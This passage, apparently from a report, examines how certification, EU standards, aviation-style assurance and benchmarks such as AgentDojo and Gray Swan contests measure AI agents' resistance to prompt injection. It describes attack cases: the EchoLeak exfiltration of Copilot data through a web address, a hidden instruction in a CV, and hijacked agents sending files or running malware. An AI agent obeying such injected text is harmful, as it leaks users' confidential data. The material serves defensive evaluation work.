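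According to Schellman, certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios derived from real incidents. That is far more than the ten injections one of the developers in the earlier example tried, but the scenarios cover many kinds of risk. If 300 of them were emails from strangers and the agent resisted them all, that would be enough to support a 1% limit, provided the attempts were independent. If the 300 were variations on ten incidents, the evidence would be weaker. Scenarios from past incidents also aren't adaptive unless the testers rework them after studying the agent's defences, so the bank should ask whether they did.

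In the refund example, the assessment report records the acceptance criteria, the findings, the repairs and the retest, and the customer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The bank has to look for the pass mark in the report because it can't tell from the certificate alone whether that mark was 1% or 10%.

AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter between annual audits. Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest. Even that evidence may be out of date, because if the developer switches models a week after a test, the new version could run for nearly three months before the next quarterly test. AIUC recommends that banks reassess an agent after a change to its model, standing instructions, tools, permissions or memory.

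#### Who profits

AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser reports Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes another step, in which AIUC helps the developer fix gaps before running the tests.

Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings, where debt issuers pay the agencies that rate their debt, a practice that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would fall on their own insurance business, so they have a reason to be strict.

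The strength of that reply depends on who pays the claims. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security tests, describes AIUC as earning commission on insurance that it prices. A company that earns commission on a policy has less reason to fail a weak agent than one that has to pay when a salary file leaks. Its losses would come later and less directly, for example if the insurer behind it withdrew after too many claims. The bank could ask AIUC what share of the losses it bears.

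The auditors also have commercial interests, since the developer chooses the auditor and audit firms compete for repeat business. Zeltser warns that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2, an older type of report on how service companies manage security. In Schellman's announcement, an AIUC co-founder praises the partnership for making certification "faster and more efficient". This is the selling point that Zeltser worries about, though it may only mean that the two firms coordinate well.

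Zeltser would treat an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence that someone has tested controls specific to agents, and would then check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. The check matters because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent" and the developer decides what to submit. A developer could get an email agent certified in a version that only reads mail, then sell the bank a version that also sends it. Zeltser examines the scheme's structure and incentives but doesn't repeat any of its tests, so a buyer can't learn from his article how well the tests find weaknesses.

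AIUC discloses its commercial interest and makes some of the same points. It wants certificates to inform a bank's judgement without replacing it, and warns that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". If every certified agent faces the same test scenarios, an attack that the tests omit could work on all of the agents.

### What conformity means in EU law

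Conformity can also have a legal effect. A harmonised standard is a European standard that standards bodies adopt at the European Commission's request to support a particular law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, authorities must presume that a product that conforms to it meets the legal requirements it covers. The EU AI Act applies this rule to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An agent that only handles office mail would probably not be high-risk.

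Article 15(5) of the Act is the most important legal requirement for prompt injection. It requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. At the Commission's request, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are preparing a standard to support it. The draft is prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026).

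According to its catalogue entry, CEN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) went out for comment as a draft on 7 May 2026 and is "Not Harmonized" under the AI Act. The German comment period, for DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), ran until 15 July. The text can still change, and under the notice on its cover page, no one may refer to it as a European Standard. So a developer can't gain a presumption of conformity by following the draft.

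EN 304 223 is a European Standard, but not every European Standard is a harmonised one that carries the presumption of conformity. The Estonian catalogue entry for this ETSI standard lists no directive or regulation, and the Commission sent its request for the AI Act standard to CEN and CENELEC. A developer can cite EN 304 223 as evidence of what it did about security, but an authority has no duty to presume from it that the system complies with the Act.

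Following a document written to support the Act does not necessarily create a presumption of conformity. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes a planned technical report on how the standards fit together, and states that following that report will not create one.

#### What the draft covers

The CEN-CENELEC draft is closer in scope to a resistance claim than the ETSI baseline is. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection separately and devotes a clause to threats to generative models. Its clauses on testing cover the choice of attacks, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, red-team testing (in which testers play the attacker), acceptance criteria and the events that call for a new test. A developer who filled in all of these for prompt injection through emails would have most of what a resistance claim needs.

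However, the draft is unlikely to specify success rates. The contents list puts the acceptance criteria on the same page as the clauses on red-team testing and model exploitation and the start of the documentation requirements, which leaves little room for rates that would suit every kind of high-risk system. The provider will probably have to set and justify its own criteria. It may also replace a technique that isn't reasonably attainable with another measure, if it justifies the choice in the technical documentation. CEN-CENELEC state in the introduction that the measures do not guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

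The draft also separates measures that prevent or detect an attack from those that "control" it by limiting or containing its consequences. This distinction is close to the one between resistance and containment. A developer who sorted its measures under these headings would see at once if it had several ways to keep hostile text out but no way to limit the damage when some got in.

#### What a presumption would settle

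Suppose CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard, the Official Journal cites it, and a developer follows it when building an agent that screens job applications. For most high-risk uses on the Act's list, including recruitment, the provider does the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body has to test the agent by attacking it.

A rejected candidate then complains that another applicant hid an instruction in white type in a CV, and that the agent ranked that CV first. The authority must presume that the agent meets the cybersecurity requirement unless it finds grounds to think otherwise. Without the standard, the developer would have had to show by its own argument that its measures were sufficient. That difference could decide a legal dispute, and it gives developers a good reason to follow the standard.

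In an assurance case, the presumption of conformity can support the claim that the developer has met its legal duty, but it doesn't change how the agent handles the CV. A claim that applicants' prompt injections succeed in at most 1% of attempts still needs the test results, whether or not the standard required the developer to produce them.

The table compares the schemes on the five questions.

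| Scheme | Requirement on prompt injection | Who checks | Method | Pass mark | How long the result holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI's EN 304 223 | Systems must "withstand" adversarial attacks | The developer or an outside assessor | TS 104 216, in development in January 2026 | None for attacks | No fixed period; retesting recommended after major updates |
| ETSI's TS 104 008 | None of its own | Whoever runs the automated checks | Continuous auditing | Depends on the requirement it is used to check | Until the next check |
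| OWASP's AISVS 1.0 | Screening and an instruction hierarchy, in the April 2026 draft | The developer, a customer or an outside auditor | Verification of each requirement at the chosen level | Each requirement met or not met | For the version of the agent that someone checked |
| NIST's overlays | No agent overlay by October 2026 | The organisation or its assessor | Examining records, interviewing staff, testing mechanisms | Left to the organisation unless an overlay sets one | Left to the organisation unless an overlay sets a period |
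| AIUC's AIUC-1 | Adversarial testing by third parties; real-time detection | Auditors accredited by AIUC, and AIUC itself | Audit of controls, plus attack scenarios | Acceptance criteria in the assessment report | One year, with quarterly tests |
| CEN-CENELEC's draft EN 18282 | A clause on threats to generative models; text may change | The provider, for most high-risk uses | Adversarial and red-team testing | Acceptance criteria, probably for the provider to set | Until an event that calls for a new test |

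## What conformity has been worth elsewhere

A bank could trust a certificate without understanding the tests behind it if products with the same certificate had rarely failed. The schemes for AI agents are too new to have such a record, but some older schemes have one. The best known of these schemes covers aircraft software, whose developers have conformed for decades to a standard that doesn't require them to measure how often the software fails.

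### Aircraft software under DO-178C

DO-178C sets out what a developer has to show before regulators approve software for an airliner. It came out in December 2011, and regulators recognised it in 2013. According to Holloway's *Explicate ‘78* (2015), compliance with the previous edition, DO-178B, had been the main route to approval for about two decades. The new edition updates the old one without rewriting it, so experience with DO-178B is still relevant.

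A separate safety assessment assigns each program to one of five levels according to the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level E (no effect). In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) counts 66 objectives in DO-178B for Level A, 65 for Level B, 57 for Level C and 28 for Level D. The developer must show, for instance, that the requirements are consistent and that tests have exercised the code. People outside the development team must do some of this work.

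Regulators want each kind of catastrophic failure to occur less than about once in a billion flying hours, and Rushby explains where the figure comes from. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about ten million hours in total. Suppose each aircraft has ten systems that could each fail catastrophically in ten ways. To expect none of those 100 kinds of failure in ten million hours, each has to occur less than once in a billion hours.

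No objective in the standard requires such a failure rate. Developers do more to show that Level A software is correct than they do for Level C software. Rushby calls it a conundrum that more evidence of correctness should give assurance of a lower failure rate.

The approach nevertheless seems to work. When Rushby wrote, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error, though software had played a part in one accident with serious injuries and in several less serious incidents. Software had also saved lives through ground-proximity warning systems, which had largely eliminated accidents in which disoriented pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground. Such accidents had previously caused half of all aviation deaths.

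Rushby's statement about crashes is now out of date. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The record is still good for the amount of flying involved, but the crashes fit a pattern Rushby had already noticed. In the incident reports he drew on, essentially all failures of flight software came from flawed requirements and none from programming errors. The 737 MAX software also largely did what its designers had specified. DO-178C seems to be good at making a program match its requirements, which helps only if the requirements are right.

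### The argument behind the objectives

If a standard makes software safe, an argument should lead from its objectives to safety. DO-178C doesn't contain that argument. Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed it for the US aviation regulator in *Explicate ’78*, a longer report from the same NASA project. They kept to the standard's wording, avoided guessing at reasons it doesn't give, and finished the reconstruction before judging the argument.

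For Level D, the main argument has two premises:

- The software requirements correctly refine what the aircraft's designers want the software to do.
- The program that runs on the aircraft satisfies those requirements.

The conclusion is that the software does its job at an acceptable level of safety. Both premises are about correctness, so the argument connects them to safety by assuming that a separate safety process has already put everything safety depends on into the requirements and will review any that the software developers add later. Holloway and Graydon accept this assumption for aircraft because such a process exists. They warn that DO-178C alone would not be enough in a field where software developers usually write their own requirements.

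The objectives about working methods mostly belong to a second argument, about how much confidence the evidence deserves. This argument covers planning, quality assurance, dealings with the regulator, checks on the testing itself, and version control. Version control is needed because a test report is useless if it describes a different program from the one on the aircraft. Moving from Level B to Level A changes only this argument.

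DO-178C is only partly a process standard. Engineers can choose their own activities, with the regulator's approval, and the main argument rests on reviews and tests of the particular program. A company's training records and risk register alone are much weaker evidence than a DO-178C file.

The reconstruction also has gaps that nobody knows how to fill. At Level D, a developer has to show that the software requirements comply with the system requirements, can be traced to them, and are accurate and consistent. At Level C, the requirements must also be verifiable and conform to the developer's standards, and the algorithms must be accurate. Neither DO-178C nor its companion guidance explains why the shorter list is enough for Level D but not for Level C, so Holloway and Graydon could only write that meeting the listed objectives is sufficient.

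The committee behind DO-178C tried to write down the reasons for its objectives. Its members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but much less about why, and less still about which levels each one should apply to. Holloway and Graydon suspect that the missing reasons help explain why companies report different treatment from different assessors.

The missing reasons also make it risky to replace one method with another. Rushby's example is a Level A objective that requires tests to exercise the program's decisions, and the conditions within them, in a particular way. Its obvious purpose is thorough testing, but it has two other benefits. Engineers have to derive the tests from the requirements, so the requirements must be very detailed, and the tests reveal code that no requirement would ever cause to run. A company that switched to another thorough method could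 lose both benefits without noticing. The draft European standard for the AI Act lets providers substitute one measure for another if they justify it, and they will face the same problem wherever the purpose of the original measure is unclear.

### How much credit the standard deserves

A good safety record doesn't prove that following a standard produced it. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway describe relying on a standard of unknown effectiveness as an experiment, because people find out only afterwards whether the systems are safe. If nobody collects suitable data, the experiment is also unplanned and unlikely to show whether the standard works.

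They object that careful developers may cause both conformity and safety. Several participants at a workshop they organised thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without the standards. No one has measured the correlation between conformity and safety either. Very rare failures are hard to count, companies have used different editions of the standards, and some assessors are reportedly more lenient than others.

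Rushby lists several other possible causes of aviation's record. Investigators study every accident and incident, and their findings influence later standards. Passenger aircraft are fundamentally similar, and major changes come 10 or 20 years apart. Few companies write the software, most of them have long experience, and manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus work closely with their suppliers. In the United States, company engineers approved by the regulator do much of the checking throughout development. They have an obvious conflict of interest, but they may know the system better than an outsider would.

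Rushby therefore concludes that "it is not known exactly how well it works, nor why". He worries that companies that outsource software to places without the same safety culture could keep the standard but lose whatever else had made it effective.

He also does a rough calculation of how much the standard contributes. Call a program perfect if it will never cause a safety failure, however long people use it. A perfect program can't fail in this sense, so:

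chance of failure ≤ chance that the program is imperfect × chance that an imperfect program fails

Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and ask for enough random testing to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Aircraft certification in effect assumes instead that an imperfect program will certainly fail. A failure rate of one in a billion would then mean that DO-178B leaves only a one-in-a-billion chance that the program is imperfect.

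Rushby doubts that any set of reviews and tests is that good. Based on known incidents, he thinks the actual failure rate of recent software may be around one in ten million hours, or worse. Manufacturers also test whole aircraft extensively, beyond what the standard gives credit for, which could plausibly bring the second factor down to one in 1,000. The standard would then only need to reduce the chance of an imperfect program to one in 10,000. These figures are rough, and Rushby says he is cutting corners, partly by mixing failures per hour with failures per demand. But the calculation suggests that some of the credit given to the standard belongs to testing it doesn't require.

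The calculation has a more direct use for an agent. Rushby discusses adding a simple monitor, a separate program that watches for violations of a safety requirement and signals other systems to ignore the main program's output when it finds one. Rushby reports that the main program's failure rate can be multiplied by the chance that the monitor is imperfect, which is a different quantity from the monitor's failure rate. Multiplying the error rates of the email filter and the model was unsafe because both might fail on the same emails.

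The code that blocks the email agent from sending files is a monitor of this kind. Suppose the model follows 5% of injected emails, and an inspection leaves a one-in-1,000 chance that the block has any flaw. Then the chance that a given injected email leads to a leaked file is at most one in 20,000. If an attacker finds a wording that works every time, the bound rises to one in 1,000, because only the block still provides protection. The one-in-1,000 figure is a judgement that somebody has to defend, and the bound covers only leaks that the block is meant to stop. Still, a developer can justify multiplying these two probabilities more easily than multiplying those for the filter and the model.

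### Process evidence and product evidence

Safety engineers have argued for decades about how much to rely on a developer's methods. McDermid (2001), in *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?*, asks whether software from the more rigorous levels of a standard carries less risk, and questions some of the assumptions behind the levels. He discusses collecting evidence about the software itself as an alternative to prescribing a process. *Software Safety Arguments* also favours such evidence, on the ground that people often can't tell, before or even during operation, whether software from a prescribed process is as safe as it needs to be. Habli and colleagues similarly complain that the link between process and behaviour is missing.

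Those who favour product evidence still need some process evidence to show that the test results are trustworthy. The sensible approach is to attach each process record to the product claim it supports. For example, a version log supports the claim that the bank received the same agent that was tested. A certificate of staff training doesn't obviously support any claim about the agent, though it may give some reason to trust the testers.

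Writing an explicit argument doesn't guarantee safety either. Rushby mentions a Nimrod military aircraft that crashed in 2006 and had a safety case that an independent review found worthless. He thinks a standard has some advantages over a case that one company writes for one product, because a standard incorporates a whole industry's experience and gives developers a solid minimum. But a standard may require too little examination of some features of a product, and people may not notice because the evidence only has to satisfy the standard.

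In *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, McDermid (2014) considers it infeasible to demonstrate a correlation between standards and accidents, and proposes judging standards by how much they reduce uncertainty. A good standard should reduce it more than a poor one, and a higher level should reduce it more than a lower one.

That criterion also works for a single requirement. Suppose the bank is unsure whether attackers succeed against the email agent in 1% of attempts or in 40%. Learning that the developer tested the agent before release, as the ETSI baseline requires, barely helps the bank decide between the two, because an agent with either rate could have gone through the test. A requirement to publish the test report, with the number of attempts and the attacks that worked, would reduce the uncertainty far more than a requirement to test, because the report could show which rate is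 closer.

A standard may also be useful because it gives an assessor power. Graydon and Holloway describe the view that assessors can refuse approval until a developer adopts a safer design, even if the standard's wording is unclear. On this view, an experienced assessor could use the ETSI requirement to "withstand" attacks to insist on a block in ordinary code. A developer faces no such pressure if it declares its own conformity or can switch to a more lenient auditor.

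The aviation case suggests four conditions that make conformity informative. Engineers can trace requirements down to the code and the tests. The technology changes slowly enough for past experience to apply. People independent of the developers review the work and can withhold approval. And decades of accident investigations have shown where the standard failed. Because nobody has separated the effects of these conditions, a scheme that copies only the paperwork may not produce the same results.

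### Cyber Essentials

Standards for aircraft software mainly address accidents rather than attacks, so the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, is a closer comparison. Graydon and Holloway report the criticism that it has had little apparent effect on measures such as the number of known vulnerabilities.

Cyber Essentials, a UK government-backed certificate for organisations, is much more modest. It covers five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, limits on who can access what, and protection against malware. For the basic certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire, which an assessor reviews. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the organisation's systems.

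The scheme concentrates on common attacks, many of which exploit faults that already have a fix. If a supplier has published an update for a fault, an assessor can check whether a laptop has the update, and installing it protects the organisation against that fault, whoever the attacker is. The link between the control and the attack is therefore much clearer than the link between an aviation objective and a crash.

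That protection lasts only as long as the firm keeps installing updates after the assessment, and it doesn't cover unpublished faults.

Insurance claims could show whether certified organisations suffer less harm. Suppose 1,000 uncertified organisations make 50 claims for cyber attacks in a year and 1,000 certified ones make four. A difference that large would be hard to dismiss, but the certificate needn't have caused all of it. An organisation that applies for one may already have competent IT staff, a cautious owner or customers who insist on good security. Its size or type of business may also attract fewer attacks.

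If certified firms make fewer claims, an insurer can charge them less, whether the controls prevent attacks or careful firms are more likely to apply. A firm deciding whether to spend money on the controls needs to know how much the controls themselves reduce claims. Researchers could find out by offering free certification to randomly chosen firms and comparing their later claims with those of firms that weren't offered it.

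Asking certified firms for their opinion wouldn't answer that question. A firm can feel better protected without suffering fewer attacks, and one that has paid for a certificate has some reason to think well of it.

Selection also matters to the bank. If only careful developers seek certificates for their agents, the bank can infer from a certificate that the developer is probably careful, even if the audit achieved nothing. That inference becomes weaker once every large customer demands a certificate, because careless developers will then get one too. The bank would then have to rely on what the audit found.

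### Microsoft 365 Copilot and EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a user's emails, documents and chats. Microsoft has announced that it holds a certificate covering Copilot under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The standard requires policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, reviews and continual improvement, but it doesn't set a maximum rate at which prompt injections may succeed.

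In June 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), an indirect prompt injection flaw in Copilot. An outsider could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it could retrieve the email along with confidential material and follow the instructions. The confidential material could then leave the company inside a web address that the employee's software loaded without the employee clicking on anything.

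Copilot had safeguards against each part of this. One looked for injected instructions, another restricted links in the answers, and a third limited which sites the software could contact. The researchers bypassed all three. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10, and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It said it knew of no affected customers.

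EchoLeak closely resembles the attack on the email agent's salary file, including the leak through a web address that a reviewer raised as a defeater in the first section. It shows that a well-resourced company with several layers of protection can still miss a way for data to get out. If a company had written a separate safeguard claim for each of the three measures, each claim might have passed its own test even though the containment claim was false.

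A company can have a certified management system and still have such a flaw. An auditor who confirms that a company assesses its AI risks and reviews its controls has not tested every way an email could leak data. A working management system should also lead a company to receive reports from outsiders and repair the flaws they find. So the flaw doesn't show that the auditor made a mistake or that Microsoft failed to conform.

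EchoLeak is evidence against a particular certificate only if the certificate covered the affected service while the flaw existed. Even then, one case can't show whether certified companies have fewer injection flaws than others, or repair them sooner. That would require comparing many products and allowing for the fact that researchers look hardest at the famous ones.

### Which conditions hold for prompt injection

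Engineers can trace some requirements for the email agent but not others. They can trace "Once the agent has read a stranger's email, the send tool refuses attachments" to a few lines of code and a set of tests. "The model ignores instructions from strangers" is just as easy to write down, but nobody can point to the part of the model that satisfies it. Developers can only test the model's behaviour, and they can't test it on every email.

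Agent technology isn't stable either. An aircraft generation lasts 10 or 20 years, while a developer may change an agent's model several times a year. Each change can alter how the agent responds to the same email. Holloway and Graydon think the US regulator may be wise to approve software only for specific products, since whether the evidence is adequate depends on details of the project. Rushby adds that the regulator certifies only complete aircraft and engines, because hazards often come from unexpected interactions between parts. For an agent, that would mean a certificate that lists the agent's model, tools, permissions and memory, and lapses when any of them changes.

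Independent review is the easiest of the aviation conditions to reproduce. Accredited auditors and outside testers already exist, and a bank can refuse to buy without their reports. But their independence helps only if they test the right thing, and many of the requirements they check set no minimum for how well a system must resist attacks.

Feedback is harder to get on prompt injection than on aviation safety. A plane crash is impossible to hide, and investigators publish what they find, but a leaked salary file may go unnoticed. OWASP's low count of injection incidents is therefore weak evidence that attacks rarely succeed. A long record without known attacks would also be a weaker predictor of future safety than a long record of safe flights, because attackers, unlike bad weather, look for a system's weaknesses.

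Cyber Essentials does deal with attackers, but it can rely on fixes that work. Once a firm has installed the update for a known fault, rewording the attack won't bring the fault back. A developer who trains a model to resist 200 known injections can't be sure it will resist the next wording. For the email agent, a control in the code around the model is closer to a software update. If a company stops the display window from loading remote pictures, an assessor can check the setting, and no wording in a stranger's email will turn the pictures back on unless the agent can change the setting.

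## What tests of agents have measured

An assessor can check a setting by looking at it, but someone has to attack an agent and count the successes to measure how often it follows instructions in a stranger's email. Researchers have had a shared benchmark for this since 2024, and some model developers now publish attack success rates when they release a model.

### How AgentDojo scores an agent

AgentDojo, a benchmark from researchers at ETH Zurich, simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and a team chat. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. The benchmark has grown since then, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900 cases.

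Each test case pairs a user's task, such as summarising unread emails, with an attacker's task, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. The software plants the attacker's text where outside text would normally appear, for instance in the body of an email. The agent then works on the user's task with simulated tools. When it finishes, ordinary code checks the state of the simulated world, for example whether a certain email was sent or money was transferred. Because no language model judges the outcome, the same behaviour always gets the same score.

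Testers can report three numbers from this:

- the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it
- the share it completes under attack
- the share of cases in which it completes the attacker's task, which is the attack success rate

The attack success rate is misleading on its own, because an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score of zero. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes PromptGuard, a detection tool that discards any email or document it flags, along with the data the agent needed. PromptGuard blocked one attack well, but the agent using it finished only 16.19% of the users' tasks.

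A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent was unable to do what the attacker wanted. AgentDojo checks for this by giving the agent the attacker's task as if it came from the user. If the agent fails even then, its failure under attack isn't evidence of resistance, and a more capable model might succeed at both. The scoring code also detects only the harms it was written to detect. For example, a check on outgoing mail would pass an agent that obeyed a hidden instruction to leave the fraud warning out of the morning summary.

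### The hijacking evaluation of January 2025

The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, used AgentDojo to test agents running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model was then among the most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest of the existing attacks succeeded in 11% of cases.

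The team and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the workspace tasks and measured them on held-out tasks, so the result doesn't just reflect tuning to particular cases. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments.

A developer could truthfully have reported the 11% in an assurance case, because it was measured on a respected benchmark. But as an estimate of what a few skilled people could do to the same model, it was wrong by a factor of seven.

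CAISI also measured five attack tasks separately, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but it varied greatly by task. Stealing the files succeeded much less often than the average, while getting the agent to run a malicious program succeeded often and could do great damage. To support a claim about leaked salary files, the developer needs the success rate for leaking files, because an average that includes other harms could be far too high or too low.

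Most benchmarks test each attack once. A language model's output varies between runs, so an attack that fails the first time may work when repeated. When CAISI tried each of the five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

### Public competitions

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, pays members of the public to break AI systems on its website. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes Gray Swan's AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge, in which participants competed for prizes by trying to make AI agents cause several kinds of harm. Some participants attacked as the user, over several turns of conversation, so the results mix direct injection with other attacks.

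Gray Swan later ran contests on indirect injection alone. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the series began in the last quarter of 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and several large developers as partners. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* analyses what was probably the first round. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded against every model at least once.

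This refutes any claim that one of the 13 models was immune, but it is weaker evidence about how often attacks succeed. The contest averaged about 19,000 attempts per model, so a single success would mean a rate of roughly 0.005%. CAISI also reports that the models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and that more capable models weren't consistently more resistant. A contest's success rate per attempt also averages beginners' first tries with experts' finished attacks, and the bank should worry more about the experts.

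Some families of attack worked across many models and scenarios. Attacks that had succeeded against a robust model were especially likely to work against weaker ones, but the reverse didn't hold. If a benchmark replays old attacks that were mostly written for weaker models, a strong new model may do better on it than it would against attacks written to target that model.

### What developers and outside testers reported in 2026

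Gray Swan has turned attacks from its contests into a benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses 1,810 of these attacks, from two rounds in early 2026, covering coding, computer use and other tools. The main result is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the harmful actions tested. OpenAI reports that, with safeguards on, this chance was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

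*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results from July. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The same comparison put GPT-5.6 Sol at 20.0%, while OpenAI later reported 27.0%. The two companies may have tested different versions of Sol, used different sets of attacks or enabled different safeguards, and OpenAI warns that its comparison figures may reflect later versions of older models. The seven-point gap between the two measurements of Sol is slightly larger than the gap between Opus 5 and Astra, so a bank shouldn't choose between those two models on these figures alone.

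OpenAI also tests with its own automated attacker, GPT-Red. Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of attempts by users to override the developer's instructions. OpenAI used the GPT-Red approach to train the model too, so the scores may partly reflect training on similar attacks. That could help explain why the internal result looks better than Gray Swan's.

The setting can matter more than the choice of model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) breaks down prompt injection results by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. VentureBeat reports that no attack succeeded in a constrained coding environment, even after 200 attempts without safeguards. When the model used a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without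 safeguards and 57.1% with them. The safeguards prevented about a quarter of the successes but left the agent vulnerable.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that prompt injection attacks on browser agents running on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. Anthropic's claim of near immunity applies to its own software, so a developer who builds an email agent on the same model has to find out which protections come with the model and which belong to Anthropic's browser product.

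Gray Swan launched an independent public tracker in December 2026, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives its best and worst results for prompt injection. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's openly available Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Anthropic's models did almost as well as Google's. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists version 2.0 of the injection benchmark, so these figures may not be comparable with those from the summer.

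The company says that it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also does business with developers, and it built 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model did worst on prompt injection. The company keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, safeguards off | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | VentureBeat |
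| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, safeguards on | – | 57.1% within 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, safeguards off | 0% | 0% within 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | Schneier |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark, safeguards on | – | 8.5% within 15 | OpenAI |
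| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks | 0.21% | – | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker | – | 2.3% within 15 | iAfrica |

### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 14% after 15 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. An email costs almost nothing to send, so a developer's promise of a 1% rate per attempt gives very little assurance against a persistent attacker. A resistance claim should state how many attempts it covers.

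We can check the formula against published results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates against that model after one, ten and 100 attempts, and several of the other tests also report results for both single and repeated attempts.

| Test | One attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks | 57% | 25 | Over 99.9% | 80% |
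| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, safeguards off | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates every time, probably because the single-attempt rate is an average over easy and hard targets. Suppose that half of the scenarios have a success rate of 2% per attempt and the other half can't be broken. The average is 1%, so the formula predicts that the attacker will break 63% of the scenarios within 100 attempts. The attacker would break only 43%, because extra attempts on the unbreakable half can't succeed.

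This doesn't reassure the bank much, because it runs one agent and doesn't know which half that agent is in. If the agent is in the vulnerable half, the attacker has an 87% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts.

A developer whose testers never succeed can still calculate an upper limit on the true success rate. If that rate were *p*, then *n* independent attempts would all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. So 300 failures support a limit of 1%, and 3,000 support 0.1%. The limit rises to about 4.7/*n* with one success and 6.3/*n* with two. For the 129 browser scenarios in which no attacker succeeded against Opus 5, the limit is 2.3%. That is a good result, but it is compatible with a true rate of one in 50 scenarios.

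### Why an adapting attacker breaks the arithmetic

Both calculations treat attempts as independent and equally likely to succeed. The formula for *k* attempts assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure, and 3/*n* assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test.

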